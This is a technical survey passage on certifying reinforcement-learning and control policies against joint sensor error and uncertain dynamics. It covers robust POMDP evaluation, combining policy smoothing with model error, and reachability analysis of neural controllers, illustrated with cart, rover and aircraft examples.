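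Bovy and colleagues show that uncertain readings can be rewritten as uncertain transitions. They make the latest reading part of the state, so that the new state is a pair (s, z), of which the policy sees only z. If the reading depends only on the new true state, the probability of moving to the pair (s′, z′) is

P(s′ | s, a) · o(z′ | s′),

where o(z′ | s′) is the probability of reading z′ in state s′. The new model has a larger set of states, but all its uncertainty is now in its transitions.

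The rewriting is exact, but the bound becomes loose if we replace the joint probabilities with a separate interval for each. Suppose a robot is equally likely to end up in the aisle or at the edge of the stairs, and its sensor misreads either position with probability at most 0.1. For each position, the probability that the robot is there and reads it correctly is between 0.45 and 0.5, and the probability that it is there and misreads it is between 0 and 0.05. These intervals allow the aisle to have probability 0.45 of a correct reading and 0 of a misreading, while the edge has 0.5 and 0.05. The four numbers add up to 1, but they put the robot at the edge with probability 0.55, even though the original model fixed that probability at 0.5.

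Kraske and colleagues avoid this by splitting each time step into two half-steps. The true state changes in the first half-step, and the agent receives its reading in the second. The probabilities within each half-step must add up to 1, so a change in the readings cannot alter the robot's position. They discount each half-step by √γ, which gives the usual factor γ for the whole step.

### Policies with finite memory

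A single noisy reading gives little information about the true state, so a good policy for a POMDP usually also uses earlier readings. A finite-state controller keeps track of them with a limited number of memory nodes. Each node n specifies an action α(n), and after a reading z the controller moves from n to node μ(n, z). For example, a robot might have a "cruise" node and a "creep" node, and switch to "creep" whenever a reading indicates that the stairs are near.

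With the controller fixed, the true state s and the memory node n determine how the rest of the run can unfold. The model is then a Markov chain over pairs (s, n), and its return can be calculated without simulation. Kraske and colleagues prove that an adversary who remembers the entire history can do no more harm than one who uses only the true state, the node and, in a run of fixed length, the number of steps left.

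In their chain, only the reading probabilities are intervals. Nothing prevents us from using intervals for the transitions as well. Write Wₖ(s, n) for the worst expected return with k steps left, and set W₀ = 0. Then, with a = α(n),

Wₖ(s, n) = min over P(· | s, a) ∈ U(s, a) of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γCₖ(s′, n) ],

Cₖ(s′, n) = min over o ∈ O(s′) of Σ o(z) · Wₖ₋₁(s′, μ(n, z)).

The first line sums over next states s′ and covers transition uncertainty. The second line sums over readings z and covers sensor error, where O(s′) is the set of allowed reading distributions in state s′. The value of W_T at the initial state and node is a joint certificate. It is exact for an adversary who can choose new probabilities at every step for every pair of state and node. Galesloot and colleagues also allow both kinds of uncertainty. They use the rewriting by Bovy and colleagues and then evaluate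 finite-state controllers by robust dynamic programming.

The intervals in both papers can change the probability of an event but cannot make an impossible event possible. Kraske and colleagues assume that a reading with probability zero in the original model keeps probability zero, and Galesloot and colleagues assume the same for transitions. If the model assigns zero probability to the camera reporting a clear aisle at the edge of the stairs, the certificate does not cover a broken camera that reports one there.

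### A 20-step example

A machine earns a reward of 1 for each step it starts, for up to 20 steps, and the episode ends when it fails. After a correct sensor reading, it takes an action that fails with probability p. Engineers estimate p = 0.01 but can't rule out values up to 0.05. The sensor gives a wrong reading with probability up to 0.1, and the machine then takes an action that fails with probability 0.3.

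If m is the probability of a misread, the failure probability at each step is

f = (1 − m)p + 0.3m.

The recursion becomes Wₖ = 1 + (1 − f)Wₖ₋₁. Rewards stop after a failure, so the adversary minimizes the return by making f as large as possible at every step, with p = 0.05 and m = 0.1. This gives f = 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.075, and the first three values of Wₖ are 1, 1.925 and 2.78. After 20 rounds, the worst-case return is (1 − 0.925²⁰)/0.075, or about 10.5.

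| Errors | Failure probability per step | Expected return | Chance of surviving all 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.010 | 18.2 | 82% |
| Uncertain dynamics only | 0.050 | 12.8 | 36% |
| Misreads only | 0.039 | 14.1 | 45% |
| Both | 0.075 | 10.5 | 21% |

A certificate that covers only uncertain dynamics would guarantee a return of 12.8, but the machine may earn 2.3 less than that if the sensor is also at fault. The joint loss is 7.7, which is less than the 9.5 we would get by adding the two separate losses. Adding them isn't safe in general, though, as in the example of the robot near the stairs. The same values of p and m are worst at every step, so it makes no difference here whether the adversary can change them during the run.

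### When many states share one sensor error

The chain with interval probabilities allows each error probability to take its worst value separately, even if all the errors have a single cause. Suppose a robot has to pass ten doorways, five with a post on the left and five with a post on the right. Because its camera is slightly misaligned, the robot hits a left post with probability x and a right post with probability 0.1 − x, where x is unknown but lies between 0 and 0.1. The robot uses the same camera throughout, so x is the same at every doorway. At worst, x is 0 or 0.1, and the robot gets through all ten doorways with probability 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. In the interval chain, x can be 0.1 at the left posts and 0 at the right posts, which lowers the worst-case probability to 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

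The bound is still sound, but it no longer reflects that an error that hurts in one place may help in another. Kraske and colleagues show this in a small example with a rover that must decide whether to cross a patch of sand. It first measures whether the grains are large or small, then whether they are smooth or angular. The rover can cross large smooth sand and small angular sand but gets stuck in the other two types.

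When the grains are large and angular, a rover that reads their size correctly enters the sand if it misreads the texture as smooth. If it mistakes the grains for small ones, it enters when it reads the texture correctly. No single texture error rate is therefore worst in both cases. When each reading probability may change by up to 0.1, the rover can enter the impassable sand with probability up to about 0.196 if the two cases share a rate, and 0.207 if each has its own. Using separate rates lowers the policy's worst-case value from 0.8521 to 0.8466.

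Kraske and colleagues keep the error shared by using a parametric Markov chain, whose probabilities are formulas containing common unknowns. The solver first treats every occurrence of an unknown as separate, which gives a conservative bound. It then splits the unknown's range into smaller pieces, within which the separate copies cannot differ by much, and repeats this until the bound is tight enough. The result is more precise than the interval chain's but takes much longer to compute.

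### When the adversary chooses, and what it sees first

With partial observation, the worst-case return can depend on whether the probabilities change during the run, even if the set is rectangular. Bovy and colleagues also allow an unknown to vary at first and become fixed partway through. For example, a city may try several positions for the monitors in its drone no-fly zones before settling on one.

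They prove that these assumptions can change the best guaranteed return. In one small example with a rectangular set, the best policy guarantees 66⅔ if the adversary must fix its choices at the start, but only 65½ if it can choose again at each step. The policy that achieves 66⅔ responds differently to two possible early observations. Its return works out as

66⅔ + 5q₁ − 5q₂,

where q₁ and q₂ are the values that the adversary gives to one unknown probability q after each observation. If q is fixed, the two terms cancel. If the adversary can wait for the observation, it can set q₁ = 0.1 and q₂ = ⅓, and the return falls to 65½.

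In an ordinary rectangular MDP, the best policy needs only the current state, so the adversary gains nothing by waiting to see what happens before it chooses. Under partial observation, the policy relies on its memory, and the adversary can use earlier observations to lower the return further.

The order of moves can matter even more. In another example, the agent chooses between two actions, and a single unknown p affects both. If the adversary has to choose p before it sees the action, the agent can guarantee 150 by tossing a coin. An adversary that sees the action first sets p to 0.1 after one action and 0.9 after the other, so every policy, including the coin toss, gets only 30. The set in this example isn't rectangular, because the same p affects both actions.

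A certificate for a robust POMDP should therefore state when the probabilities become fixed and whether the adversary sees the action first. Earlier work did not always make this clear. Bovy and colleagues found that the problem in Saghafian's 2018 method is defined with one fixed but unknown model, but the algorithm solves the version in which the probabilities can change. For a lower bound, the safe choice is to assume an adversary who sees the action first and can choose new probabilities at each step.

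### The largest sensor error a policy can tolerate

Kraske and colleagues search for the largest tolerable sensor error by allowing each reading probability to move by at most δ from its original value. A larger δ gives the adversary more options, so the worst return can only fall or stay the same. Bisection can therefore find the largest acceptable δ. The algorithm tests the midpoint of the remaining range, keeps the half that contains the answer, and repeats. About 24 halvings reduce the range from 1 to the chosen tolerance of 10⁻⁷.

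Each test runs robust value iteration on the chain of half-steps. The result is exact in theory, but the program stops the iteration early, so it guarantees the acceptable return only to within about 10⁻⁷.

The largest tests used RockSample, a standard problem in which a rover moves over a grid and uses a noisy sensor to judge which rocks are worth sampling. Here the policy may lose at most 10% of its original return, and the sensor error may depend on the history:

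| Grid and rocks | States in the model | Memory nodes | States in the chain | Time | Largest δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3, 3 rocks | 73 | 13 | 1,899 | 1.4 s | 0.28 |
| 5 × 5, 5 rocks | 801 | 21 | 33,643 | 1.7 s | 0.47 |
| 7 × 7, 7 rocks | 6,273 | 30 | 376,381 | 5.8 min | 0.74 |
| 8 × 8, 8 rocks | 16,385 | 47 | 1,540,191 | 31 min | 0.42 |

The chain has twice as many states as there are pairs of model state and memory node, plus a starting state. A robot model with 10,000 positions, 36 headings and 10 speeds has 3.6 million states. With a 10-node controller, the chain would have 72 million states, about 47 times as many as the largest chain in the table.

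Calculations that keep the error shared between states were much slower. The 7 × 7 problem took the solver about three and a half hours. In a version of the Tiger problem, where the agent listens at two doors to work out which one hides a tiger, the solver ran out of memory with only 14 model states. The number of relevant unknowns mattered more than the number of states. The RockSample problems had only two relevant unknowns after simplification, while this version of Tiger had ten.

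How much error a policy tolerates depends heavily on the task. In Tiger, a δ of only 0.015 could reduce the return by 25%. In a 5 × 5 RockSample problem, the same loss required a δ of 0.71, and even δ = 1 reduced the return by no more than 35%. Kraske and colleagues also tested at least 100,000 random models at the edges of the allowed range for each problem. With a shared sensor error, the worst of these models matched the loss predicted for errors that depend on the history. The interval chain was therefore not too cautious in those problems, unlike in the small rover example.

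The method can also help engineers choose between policies. In a quality-control example, one policy uses a 99% accurate inspection machine, and another is designed for a machine that is about 90% accurate. Both initially let through about one in 100 faulty parts, but the policy for the less accurate machine tolerates far more additional measurement error.

All of these experiments use known transition probabilities in the first half-step, so the largest δ is a guarantee about sensor error alone. In the 20-step example, suppose an expected return of 12 is acceptable. The machine can then tolerate a misread probability of up to 16.6% if p is known to be 0.01, but only 3.3% if p may be as high as 0.05. The bisection would also work with intervals on the transition probabilities, since a larger δ still cannot raise the worst-case return.

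Kraske and colleagues also mention 2025 work by Demirci and colleagues that covers errors in both the transition and observation models. That work bounds how far a policy designed with approximate models falls short of the best possible policy, which is different from guaranteeing a minimum return for the policy in the worst case.

### Searching for a controller with a better guarantee

Finding the best controller is much harder than evaluating a given one. Pessimistic iterative planning, the method of Galesloot and colleagues, alternates between the two tasks. It picks one POMDP from the uncertainty set, finds a controller for it, and calculates that controller's worst case over the whole set. A linear program then selects a POMDP that is as bad as possible for this controller, and the method repeats with that POMDP.

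Their implementation uses a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from earlier inputs. In each round, a conventional solver supplies a policy for the current POMDP, and the network learns to imitate it from simulated runs. The algorithm then extracts a finite-state controller from the trained network. Unlike an earlier method based on convex optimisation, this one doesn't require an engineer to choose the memory size in advance. In the experiments, giving the earlier method more memory sometimes made its results worse.

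Galesloot and colleagues tested their method on four benchmark problems. Its controllers were competitive with those of the earlier method and sometimes better. They were also more robust than controllers trained on one fixed POMDP or on randomly chosen ones, so training on the worst cases helped.

Because of the neural network, a training round may not improve the controller, so the algorithm saves the best one it has found so far. A poor round may waste time, but it can't make the certificate wrong, because robust dynamic programming checks each extracted controller separately. The certificate applies only to the extracted controller, and the expected performance of the network itself can only be estimated by simulation.

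## Can two separate certificates be added together?

Two separate certificates cannot, in general, be added together. As with the robot near the stairs, a controller can pass one check for sensor error and another for unknown dynamics, yet fail when both errors occur in the same run. Two certificates combine soundly if one holds in every environment that the other allows, as is the case with policy smoothing.

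### A cart that passes both checks and fails the joint one

Suppose a cart on a rail should stay near the centre, at position 0. A commanded move u changes its position s to

s′ = s + b·u,

where the gain b is the distance the cart travels for each metre commanded. The nominal gain is 1, but the true gain may lie anywhere from 0.8 to 1.2. The controller tries to return to the centre in one move, so it commands u = −(s + e), where e is the error in the measured position, at most 0.5 metres either way. The cart starts within 0.5 metres of the centre and is safe as long as it stays within 0.6.

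Substituting the command into the equation of motion gives

s′ = (1 − b)s − b·e.

If the gain is exactly 1, the new position is −e, so the cart stays within 0.5 metres. If the sensor is exact, each move cuts the cart's distance from the centre by at least 80%. But suppose the cart starts at 0.5, the sensor reads 1.0 and the gain is 1.2. The controller commands a move of −1.0, and the cart travels 1.2 metres and stops at −0.7.

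| Errors | Farthest distance after one step (metres) | Farthest distance in the long run (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor only | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gain only | 0.1 | 0 |
| Both | 0.7 | 0.75 |

Even a very limited adversary can cause this failure. The gain can stay at 1.2 throughout the run, and the sensor can overstate the distance from the centre by 0.5 every time, so the same position always produces the same reading.

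The cause is that the unknown gain multiplies the sensor error. We can write the new position as

s′ = −e + (1 − b)s − (b − 1)e.

The separate checks cover the terms −e and (1 − b)s, which contribute at most 0.5 and 0.1 after one step. Their sum is 0.6, exactly the safety limit, so an engineer who added the two results would declare the cart safe. The remaining term is the product of the gain error and the sensor error, and here it adds another 0.1. Neither check can detect this term because it is zero whenever either error is zero.

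Without sensor error, the cart eventually settles at the centre, where the gain no longer matters. Sensor error keeps the cart away from the centre, so the gain error continues to matter. The largest long-run distance r from the centre then satisfies r = 0.2r + 0.6, so r = 0.75.

More generally, if the gain is within d of 1 and the sensor error is at most ē, the long-run distance is at most (1 + d)ē/(1 − d). With a sensor error of 0.5, the cart is safe only if engineers know the gain to within about 9%. With an exact sensor, any gain between 0 and 2 would be safe.

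The cart example also shows that no useful general formula can bound the return under both errors from the two separate worst-case returns alone. Suppose the agent earns 1 for a safe run and 0 otherwise. Its worst return is 1 under sensor error alone, 1 under gain error alone, and 0 under both. A sound formula must therefore give 0 whenever both separate returns are 1, which makes it useless for every other system with perfect separate scores.

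### When the joint loss is smaller than the sum

One error can also prevent another from having its full effect, which is why the joint loss in the 20-step machine example was smaller than the sum of the separate losses. In that example, a misread makes the machine take a different action, so the uncertain risk of its usual action no longer applies. Uncertain dynamics alone raise the failure probability per step by 0.040, and misreads alone raise it by 0.029, but together they raise it by 0.065, less than the sum of 0.069. The losses overlap further during the run because a machine that has already failed cannot fail again.

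The sum of the separate losses is therefore too high for the machine and too low for the cart. Without further knowledge of the system, it isn't a reliable upper or lower bound.

### Combining policy smoothing with an uncertain kernel

We derive the following combination from known theorems by an elementary argument, and it is not a published result. The policy smoothing bound on the success probability under attack, Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ), holds in every environment that follows the same rule with and without the attack. We can therefore apply it separately to each kernel in the uncertainty set U.

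Let p_min be a number that lies at or below the unattacked success probability for every allowed kernel. Because the smoothing formula increases with p, the success probability is at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_min) − ε/σ )

for every kernel in U and every attack within the budget. This is a joint certificate. It avoids the problem with the cart because the smoothing bound applies under the worst kernel as well as the nominal one.

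Simulation alone cannot establish p_min. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* reports about 0.46 seconds per episode for one-goal Pong at the smallest noise level, so 10,000 episodes under one kernel take about 77 minutes. Testing 100 kernels would take more than five days and would not prove anything about the kernels between them.

The theorem also lets each new state depend on the whole past, which in *Policy Smoothing* includes the total offset added to each earlier reading. The kernel may therefore change from step to step and depend on the history. In that case, p_min has to hold for every such kernel, and a bound for constant kernels is not enough.

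The certificate also covers a single opponent who controls both the observations and the dynamics. Once the opponent's random choices are fixed, its attack and the kernel it picks at each step are both functions of the history so far. The same rule for picking kernels defines an environment without the attack, and p_min holds there too.

### Bounding the effect of a wrong kernel

A simple way to find p_min is to bound the distance between the true kernel and a nominal one. Suppose that, after any history, the true and nominal distributions of the next state differ by at most η in total variation. We can then construct a coupling of the two environments, in which they run side by side with the same sensor noise and the same random choices by the policy. As long as the two runs have agreed so far, they agree at the next step with probability at least 1 − η.

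The runs agree for all T steps with probability at least (1 − η)ᵀ, and as long as they agree they have the same outcome. If p is the success probability under the nominal kernel, we can therefore use

p_min = p − (1 − (1 − η)ᵀ).

Lobel and Parr (2024) prove a closely related result in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*. They measure the overlap of two distributions by summing the smaller of the two probabilities over all states. For two fixed kernels, they show that the state distributions after t steps overlap by at least (1 − η)ᵗ.

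A reward threshold depends on the whole history, not just the state at one moment, but the argument extends to histories. Let μ(h) and μ′(h) be the probabilities of a history h in the two environments, and let P and P′ be their kernels. Then

min( μ(h)P(s′|h), μ′(h)P′(s′|h) ) ≥ min( μ(h), μ′(h) ) · min( P(s′|h), P′(s′|h) ).

Summing this over the next states s′ and histories h shows that each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − η of the overlap, even when the kernels depend on the history.

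*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) uses a simpler bound, under which the distance after T steps is at most the smaller of Tη and 1. For η = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, this bound reaches 1 and certifies nothing, while the coupling bound still leaves an overlap of 0.37. Lobel and Parr explain that the usual recursive proof counts some of the lost probability more than once. Their bound on the loss of return is the best possible in general. In their example, an agent stays in a rewarding state forever under one kernel, but under the other it leaves permanently with probability η at each step, so it is still there after T steps with probability exactly (1 − η)ᵀ.

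### The order of the two steps

We can also apply the smoothing bound to the nominal kernel first and subtract the effect of the wrong kernel afterwards. The coupling still works under attack, because the attacker makes the same choices in both environments for as long as their histories agree. The success probability is therefore also at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ ) − (1 − (1 − η)ᵀ).

For p = 0.95, ε/σ = 0.5 and η = 0.001, the two formulas give:

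| Steps | Chance that the runs agree, at least | Subtract, then smooth | Smooth, then subtract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any number, fixed dynamics | 1 | 0.874 | 0.874 |
| 100 | 0.905 | 0.711 | 0.779 |
| 200 | 0.819 | 0.593 | 0.693 |
| 500 | 0.606 | 0.360 | 0.480 |
| 1,000 | 0.368 | 0.165 | 0.242 |

Smoothing first gives the higher bound in all these cases. When p is near 0.95, each percentage point subtracted before smoothing lowers the final bound by about two points. Both bounds are sound, so a certifier can use whichever is higher.

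The bound for smoothing first does add two losses, which for 200 steps are 0.076 from the attack and 0.181 from the wrong kernel. This doesn't contradict the cart example, because the 0.181 limits how much a wrong kernel can change the probability of any outcome, for any policy and under any attack. It doesn't come from checking the kernel alone, so we could not replace it with zero even if a test without attacks found that the wrong kernel did no harm.

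The table uses the same total attacker budget for every episode length. Over 200 steps, a budget of 0.5σ allows a constant error of only about 0.035σ per step.

We can often certify a higher expected return by counting, for each reward, only the model error accumulated up to that step. *Policy Smoothing* certifies Cartpole by bounding the reward at each step separately and adding the bounds. The reward at step t depends only on what happened up to then, so later errors in the kernel cannot affect it. Suppose the agent earns 0 or 1 at each of 200 steps, and earns 1 with probability at least 0.95 every time. With the other numbers unchanged, the certified return is 175 under fixed dynamics. It falls to 139 if we count the whole episode's model error at every step, but only to 156 if we count the error so far.

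### When a robust calculation does better

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites Lobel and Parr's result and suggests that better bounds must come from how a simulator learns, not from sharper analysis of its errors. Another option for a certifier is to use knowledge of the task.

A wrong kernel at one step lowers the success probability by at most η times the difference in success probability between the best and worst next states, so it does no harm if the robot is equally likely to succeed wherever it lands. The coupling bound can be loose because it treats every departure from the nominal run as a failure. If the landing place matters at only 10 of the 200 steps, p_min is about 0.940 instead of 0.769, and subtracting before smoothing gives a certified probability of 0.85 instead of 0.59. We have to subtract first here because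 an attack could make the landing place matter at other steps too.

Robust value iteration, which needs a finite model and a rectangular set U, finds these differences automatically. Grand-Clément treats the evaluation of a fixed policy as a separate MDP in which the decision-maker tries to minimise the return. If success means reaching a reward threshold, the state must also record the reward collected so far. The calculation needs the probability of each action in each state after smoothing noise is added, or sound bounds on that probability. If the agent stores several noisy video frames, those frames become part of the state and can take infinitely many values, so the model is no longer finite.

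A model small enough for this calculation may also be small enough for an exact joint calculation without smoothing. The combination is most useful when the true state is simple but the readings are complex. For example, a warehouse robot may have only a few thousand possible positions, while its camera produces images with thousands of pixels. Policy smoothing doesn't require a list of all the possible false images, which would be too long to compile.

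### The closest published methods

As of October 2026, no published certificate appears to combine policy smoothing with an uncertain kernel. One of the newest, by Li and colleagues, keeps the kernel fixed. *ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) certifies against attacks on observations and attacks on actions, but separately. In the action attack, the adversary can change a limited number of the agent's choices, and the agent prepares for this by sometimes choosing a different action at random.

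Changing an action can have the same effect as changing the dynamics. If the robot commands a left turn and the adversary substitutes a right turn, the result is the same as if the wheels had responded wrongly. A certificate against both attacks in the same run would therefore cover some transition uncertainty, but only for transitions that another available action could have produced.

The ReCePS approach could also cover an uncertain kernel directly if we enlarged its distance limit to include the model error. For 200 steps and the numbers above, the attack contributes 0.197 in total variation and the kernel contributes 0.181. The certified success probability is then 0.57, which is sound but lower than the 0.69 from smoothing first.

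### Why small errors at every step are a problem

Total variation is a poor measure for errors like the cart's. The cart's motion has no randomness, so gains of 1 and 1.2 take it to different places for any nonzero command. η is then 1, and the coupling bound guarantees nothing. Random jolts would help only if they were much larger than the error. If the jolts have a standard deviation of 0.1 metres and the gain error moves the cart by 0.2 metres, η is still 0.68. For η to fall to 0.001, the shift would have to be about 1/400 of the jolts' standard deviation.

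The bound works better for rare faults, such as a wheel that slips on one command in 1,000, but proving that a fault is rare takes a lot of data. To keep the loss from the kernel below one percentage point over 200 steps, η can be no more than about 0.00005. Engineers would need about 60,000 moves without a fault to claim this with 95% confidence, even if they can recognise every fault and faults are equally likely in all states. If the estimate of p also has 95% confidence, the two claims hold together with at least 90% confidence.

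## Can reachability analysis prove safety under both kinds of error?

Reachability analysis can prove safety under both kinds of error if engineers know the equations of motion apart from a disturbance, and know limits on both the disturbance and the observation error. Published methods include both in one calculation, although few experiments vary the two together. The analysis follows sets of states instead of single runs. The reachable set at step t contains every state the system could be in at that step, for any allowed start, disturbance and observation error. If none of these sets contains a failure state, no run can fail.

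Exact reachable sets usually have complicated shapes, so computers work with an over-approximation. This is a simpler set, such as a box, that contains every reachable state and perhaps some states that cannot occur. If the box stays clear of the stairs, so does the robot. If the box touches the stairs, the proof fails, but the robot may still be safe.

### Following a box of positions

The cart that failed under both errors can pass with a better sensor. It tries to return to the centre of its rail in one move, and travels between 0.8 and 1.2 metres for each metre commanded. Suppose it starts within 0.5 metres of the centre and must stay within 0.6 metres of it, and the better sensor's error is at most 0.3 metres.

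To propagate the box by one step, we widen it by the sensor error, so the readings, and therefore the commands, lie between −0.8 and 0.8. A cart at 0.5 reads at least 0.2, so it always heads back towards the centre. If we keep this link between position and command, the farthest next position is 0.2 × 0.5 + 1.2 × 0.3 = 0.46. If we instead allow any command from any position, the calculation includes an impossible case in which the cart starts at 0.5 and travels another 0.96 metres outwards, ending at 1.46.

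| Step | Limit if any command can occur anywhere (metres) | Limit if the command depends on the position (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1.46 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 3.57 | 0.452 |
| 3 | 8.22 | 0.450 |

Both calculations are sound, but only the one that keeps the link proves the cart safe. That proof covers runs of any length because the box after one step lies inside the starting box, so the cart can never get farther than 0.5 metres from the centre.

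### Bounding a neural controller

A neural network has no simple formula that links readings to commands. Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, recover an approximate link with CROWN, an algorithm that bounds a network's output. For all readings y in a given box, CROWN finds two linear functions with

Φy + β ≤ π(y) ≤ Ψy + α.

The slopes Φ and Ψ preserve much of the connection between the reading and the command. The two bounds are usually closer together when the box is smaller.

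The system in their paper is

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + c + ωₜ,

yₜ = Cᵀxₜ + νₜ,

uₜ = π(yₜ),

where x is the state, y the reading and u the command. A, B, C and c are known. The process noise ω disturbs the motion, and the measurement noise ν disturbs the reading. Nobody needs to know the probabilities of the noise values, only an upper and a lower limit for each component. Since ω is a form of transition uncertainty and ν is an observation perturbation, a proof for this system is a joint certificate of safety.

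To find out how far the next state can lie in some direction a, the method replaces the network with whichever linear bound pushes the state farther in that direction. Let Υ be the slope of that bound and Γ its constant part. The farthest point is then at most

max over x in Xₜ of a(A + BΥCᵀ)x + a(BΓ + c) + max over ν of aBΥν + max over ω of aω,

where Xₜ is the current set of states. The first maximum is a linear program, which means maximising a linear function over a set with flat sides. Computers solve such problems quickly. Repeating the calculation in different directions gives the sides of the next set.

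In this formula, the two kinds of noise only add constants, so including them takes almost no extra time. Measurement noise also enlarges the box of possible readings, which loosens the bounds on the network.

If Xₜ is a box, a direct formula replaces the linear program and gives the same answer. For a quadrotor, the formula cut the running time from about 2.4 seconds to 0.11.

### Splitting the starting set

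A large starting set makes the bounds on the network loose. Everett and colleagues therefore split the set into cells, propagate each cell separately, and take the union of the results. The union is still sound because every starting state belongs to some cell.

The table compares several methods on a noise-free system with a position and a velocity, controlled by a small network. It shows how much larger each method's computed set was than the smallest box around the simulated states. An excess of 1 means twice the area.

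| Method | Time (seconds) | Excess area |
|---|---|---|
| CROWN, with any command allowed anywhere | 0.023 | 654,556 |
| Linear bounds, one cell | 0.017 | 1,590 |
| Semidefinite program, one cell | 42.6 | 207 |
| Linear bounds, 16 cells | 0.263 | 34 |
| Semidefinite program, 16 cells | 670 | 12 |

The semidefinite program comes from Reach-SDP, a 2020 method that solves a harder optimisation problem to get tighter sets. With 16 cells, the linear method produced a set about six times tighter than the unsplit semidefinite program did, in less than 1% of the time. The linear method's set still had 35 times the area of the box around the simulated states, or about six times the width in each direction.

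Splitting works best when the state has few components. Cutting each component into four pieces gives 16 cells for two components and 4,096 for six. Everett and colleagues also describe a method that uses simulations to choose which cells to split further, to avoid further work on cells whose results are already tight.

### A quadrotor with both kinds of noise

The test that includes both errors uses a quadrotor model with three positions and three velocities. Its network has two hidden layers of 32 neurons and imitates a conventional controller. Everett and colleagues allowed measurement noise of up to 0.001 and process noise of up to 0.005 in each of the six components. They computed box-shaped reachable sets for 12 steps, or 1.2 seconds of flight, in 0.11 seconds. The boxes stayed close enough to the simulated positions to be useful.

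This test was short and had little noise. If the positions are in metres, the sensor is accurate to one millimetre. The test also shows only the sets, with no obstacle to avoid. The model uses a simple approximation of continuous motion in fixed time steps, so a strict guarantee for a real aircraft would have to include the approximation error in the disturbance.

The method scales to large systems. Everett and colleagues computed sets for a 270-dimensional model of part of the International Space Station in about 25 seconds.

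The formulation assumes that A and B are known exactly and leaves uncertain matrices to future work. An unknown mass or floor grip changes B, but an engineer can still cover this by treating its effect as process noise, if the commands are bounded. The cart's gain is within 0.2 of its nominal value and its first command is at most 0.8 metres, so the uncertain gain adds an error of at most 0.16 metres. Adding the sensor error of 0.3 metres gives 0.46 metres, the same limit as before. This treatment usually gives a looser limit, because it allows the full disturbance even when the command is small.

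*Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) handles nonlinear motion by building a larger system that tracks an upper and a lower limit for each state component. A single simulation of this system gives a box containing all possible states. The model includes a bounded disturbance, but the network receives the true state. Covering sensor error as well would require widening the box of network inputs at every moment, as is done for the cart.

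### When nobody knows the disturbance in advance

A boat may lose part of a motor's power or enter a current that its designers didn't expect. Rober, Mahesh and colleagues (2023), in *Online Data-Driven Safety Certification for Systems Subject to Unknown Disturbances*, estimate the disturbance while the vehicle is moving by finding which disturbances would best explain recent measurements. They then compute reachable sets from that estimate. In tests on an uncrewed boat, their program repeated the calculation ten times a second.

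The proof assumes that the estimates of the disturbance's current mean and spread are accurate, and that both can change only by a limited amount per step. It also cuts off the disturbance's normal distribution at a chosen number of standard deviations. At three standard deviations, a single value falls outside the limits only 0.27% of the time, but over ten steps with six independent components, the chance that at least one value falls outside is about 15%.

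Sensor noise affects only the starting set in this method. After that, the method assumes the boat acts on its true state, while the real boat keeps acting on noisy readings. The certificate therefore covers uncertainty in the boat's present position and future dynamics, but not future sensor errors.

### Working backwards from failure

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability starts from the failure states and works backwards in time. Let l(x) be the distance from state x to the nearest failure state, with negative values inside the failure set. The value V(x, t) is the smallest l reached between time t and the horizon T when the controller tries to maximize that minimum and the disturbance tries to minimize it. If V is positive, the controller can keep the system safe until T. The states where V is zero or negative form the backward reachable tube, from which the disturbance can force a failure.

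The value satisfies

min{ ∂V/∂t + H, l(x) − V } = 0, with V(x, T) = l(x),

where

H = max over u of min over d of ∇V · f(x, u, d).

The gradient ∇V points towards safer states, and f is the velocity of the system, so H is the rate at which the motion increases the safety margin. The second term in the braces keeps V from exceeding the current distance to failure. A program solves the equation on a grid of states, working backwards in time from T.

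This version assumes the controller has access to the true state, because the calculation picks the best command u separately for each x. Suppose a robot gets the same sensor reading 2 metres from the stairs as it does at 2.2 metres. The calculation may have it brake at 2 metres and drive on at 2.2, but the real robot has to do the same thing in both places.

Lin and colleagues avoid the problem by analysing a fixed controller. In their method, RoVer-CoRe, the system moves according to

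h(x, d, e) = f( x, π(q(p(x), e)), d ),

where p is the sensor, q the state estimator, π the controller and e the perceptual error. The rate of change becomes

H = min over d and e of ∇V · h(x, d, e).

The minimum covers the disturbance and the perceptual error together, including cases like the cart's, where the harm comes from their product.

The minimum can be hard to compute because h contains the camera, the estimator and the controller. Lin and colleagues simplify the computation by assuming that the estimated state is x + e, with e inside a box. The box can always be large enough to contain every error that occurs in use, but a larger box makes the result looser.

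### An aircraft that steers by camera

The minimum has an exact solution if the controller is simple. One case study in the paper is an aircraft that taxis at 5 metres per second and must stay within 10 metres of the runway's centre line. A neural network looks at camera images and estimates the sideways position p and the heading error θ. The controller then turns at a rate of

u = tan(−0.013 p̂ − 0.44 θ̂),

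where the hats mark estimates. This formula always moves in one direction as either estimate increases, so the worst error lies at one end of its range. The sign of the gradient determines which end. Computing the value function for a 20-second run on a grid of about a million states took at most two seconds.

Lin and colleagues derived the error limits from the network's errors on simulated test images. The aircraft was provably safe from its starting position when the limits covered up to 99.68% of the observed errors. At 99.7% coverage the original controller was unsafe, but they used the same analysis to find other steering constants that kept the aircraft on the runway. The analysis also showed that if the controller reacts too strongly to sideways position, a wrong estimate makes it overcorrect and leave the runway. If it reacts too strongly to heading, the aircraft can drift sideways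 while appearing aligned in the estimates.

At the stated coverage, about one error in 300 falls outside the limits assumed in the proof. If the camera took one image per second and the errors were independent, the errors in all 20 images of a run would fall within the limits about 94% of the time. At ten images per second, this would drop to 53%. The certificate no longer applies to a run with an error outside the limits, though such an error doesn't necessarily cause an accident.

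### A rover with a neural controller

If the controller is itself a neural network, RoVer-CoRe bounds the minimum instead of computing it. For every state x, a network verifier finds a box U(x) that contains all the commands the network could give for any allowed e. The program then lets the adversary choose any command in the box:

H ≥ min over d and u in U(x) of ∇V · f(x, u, d).

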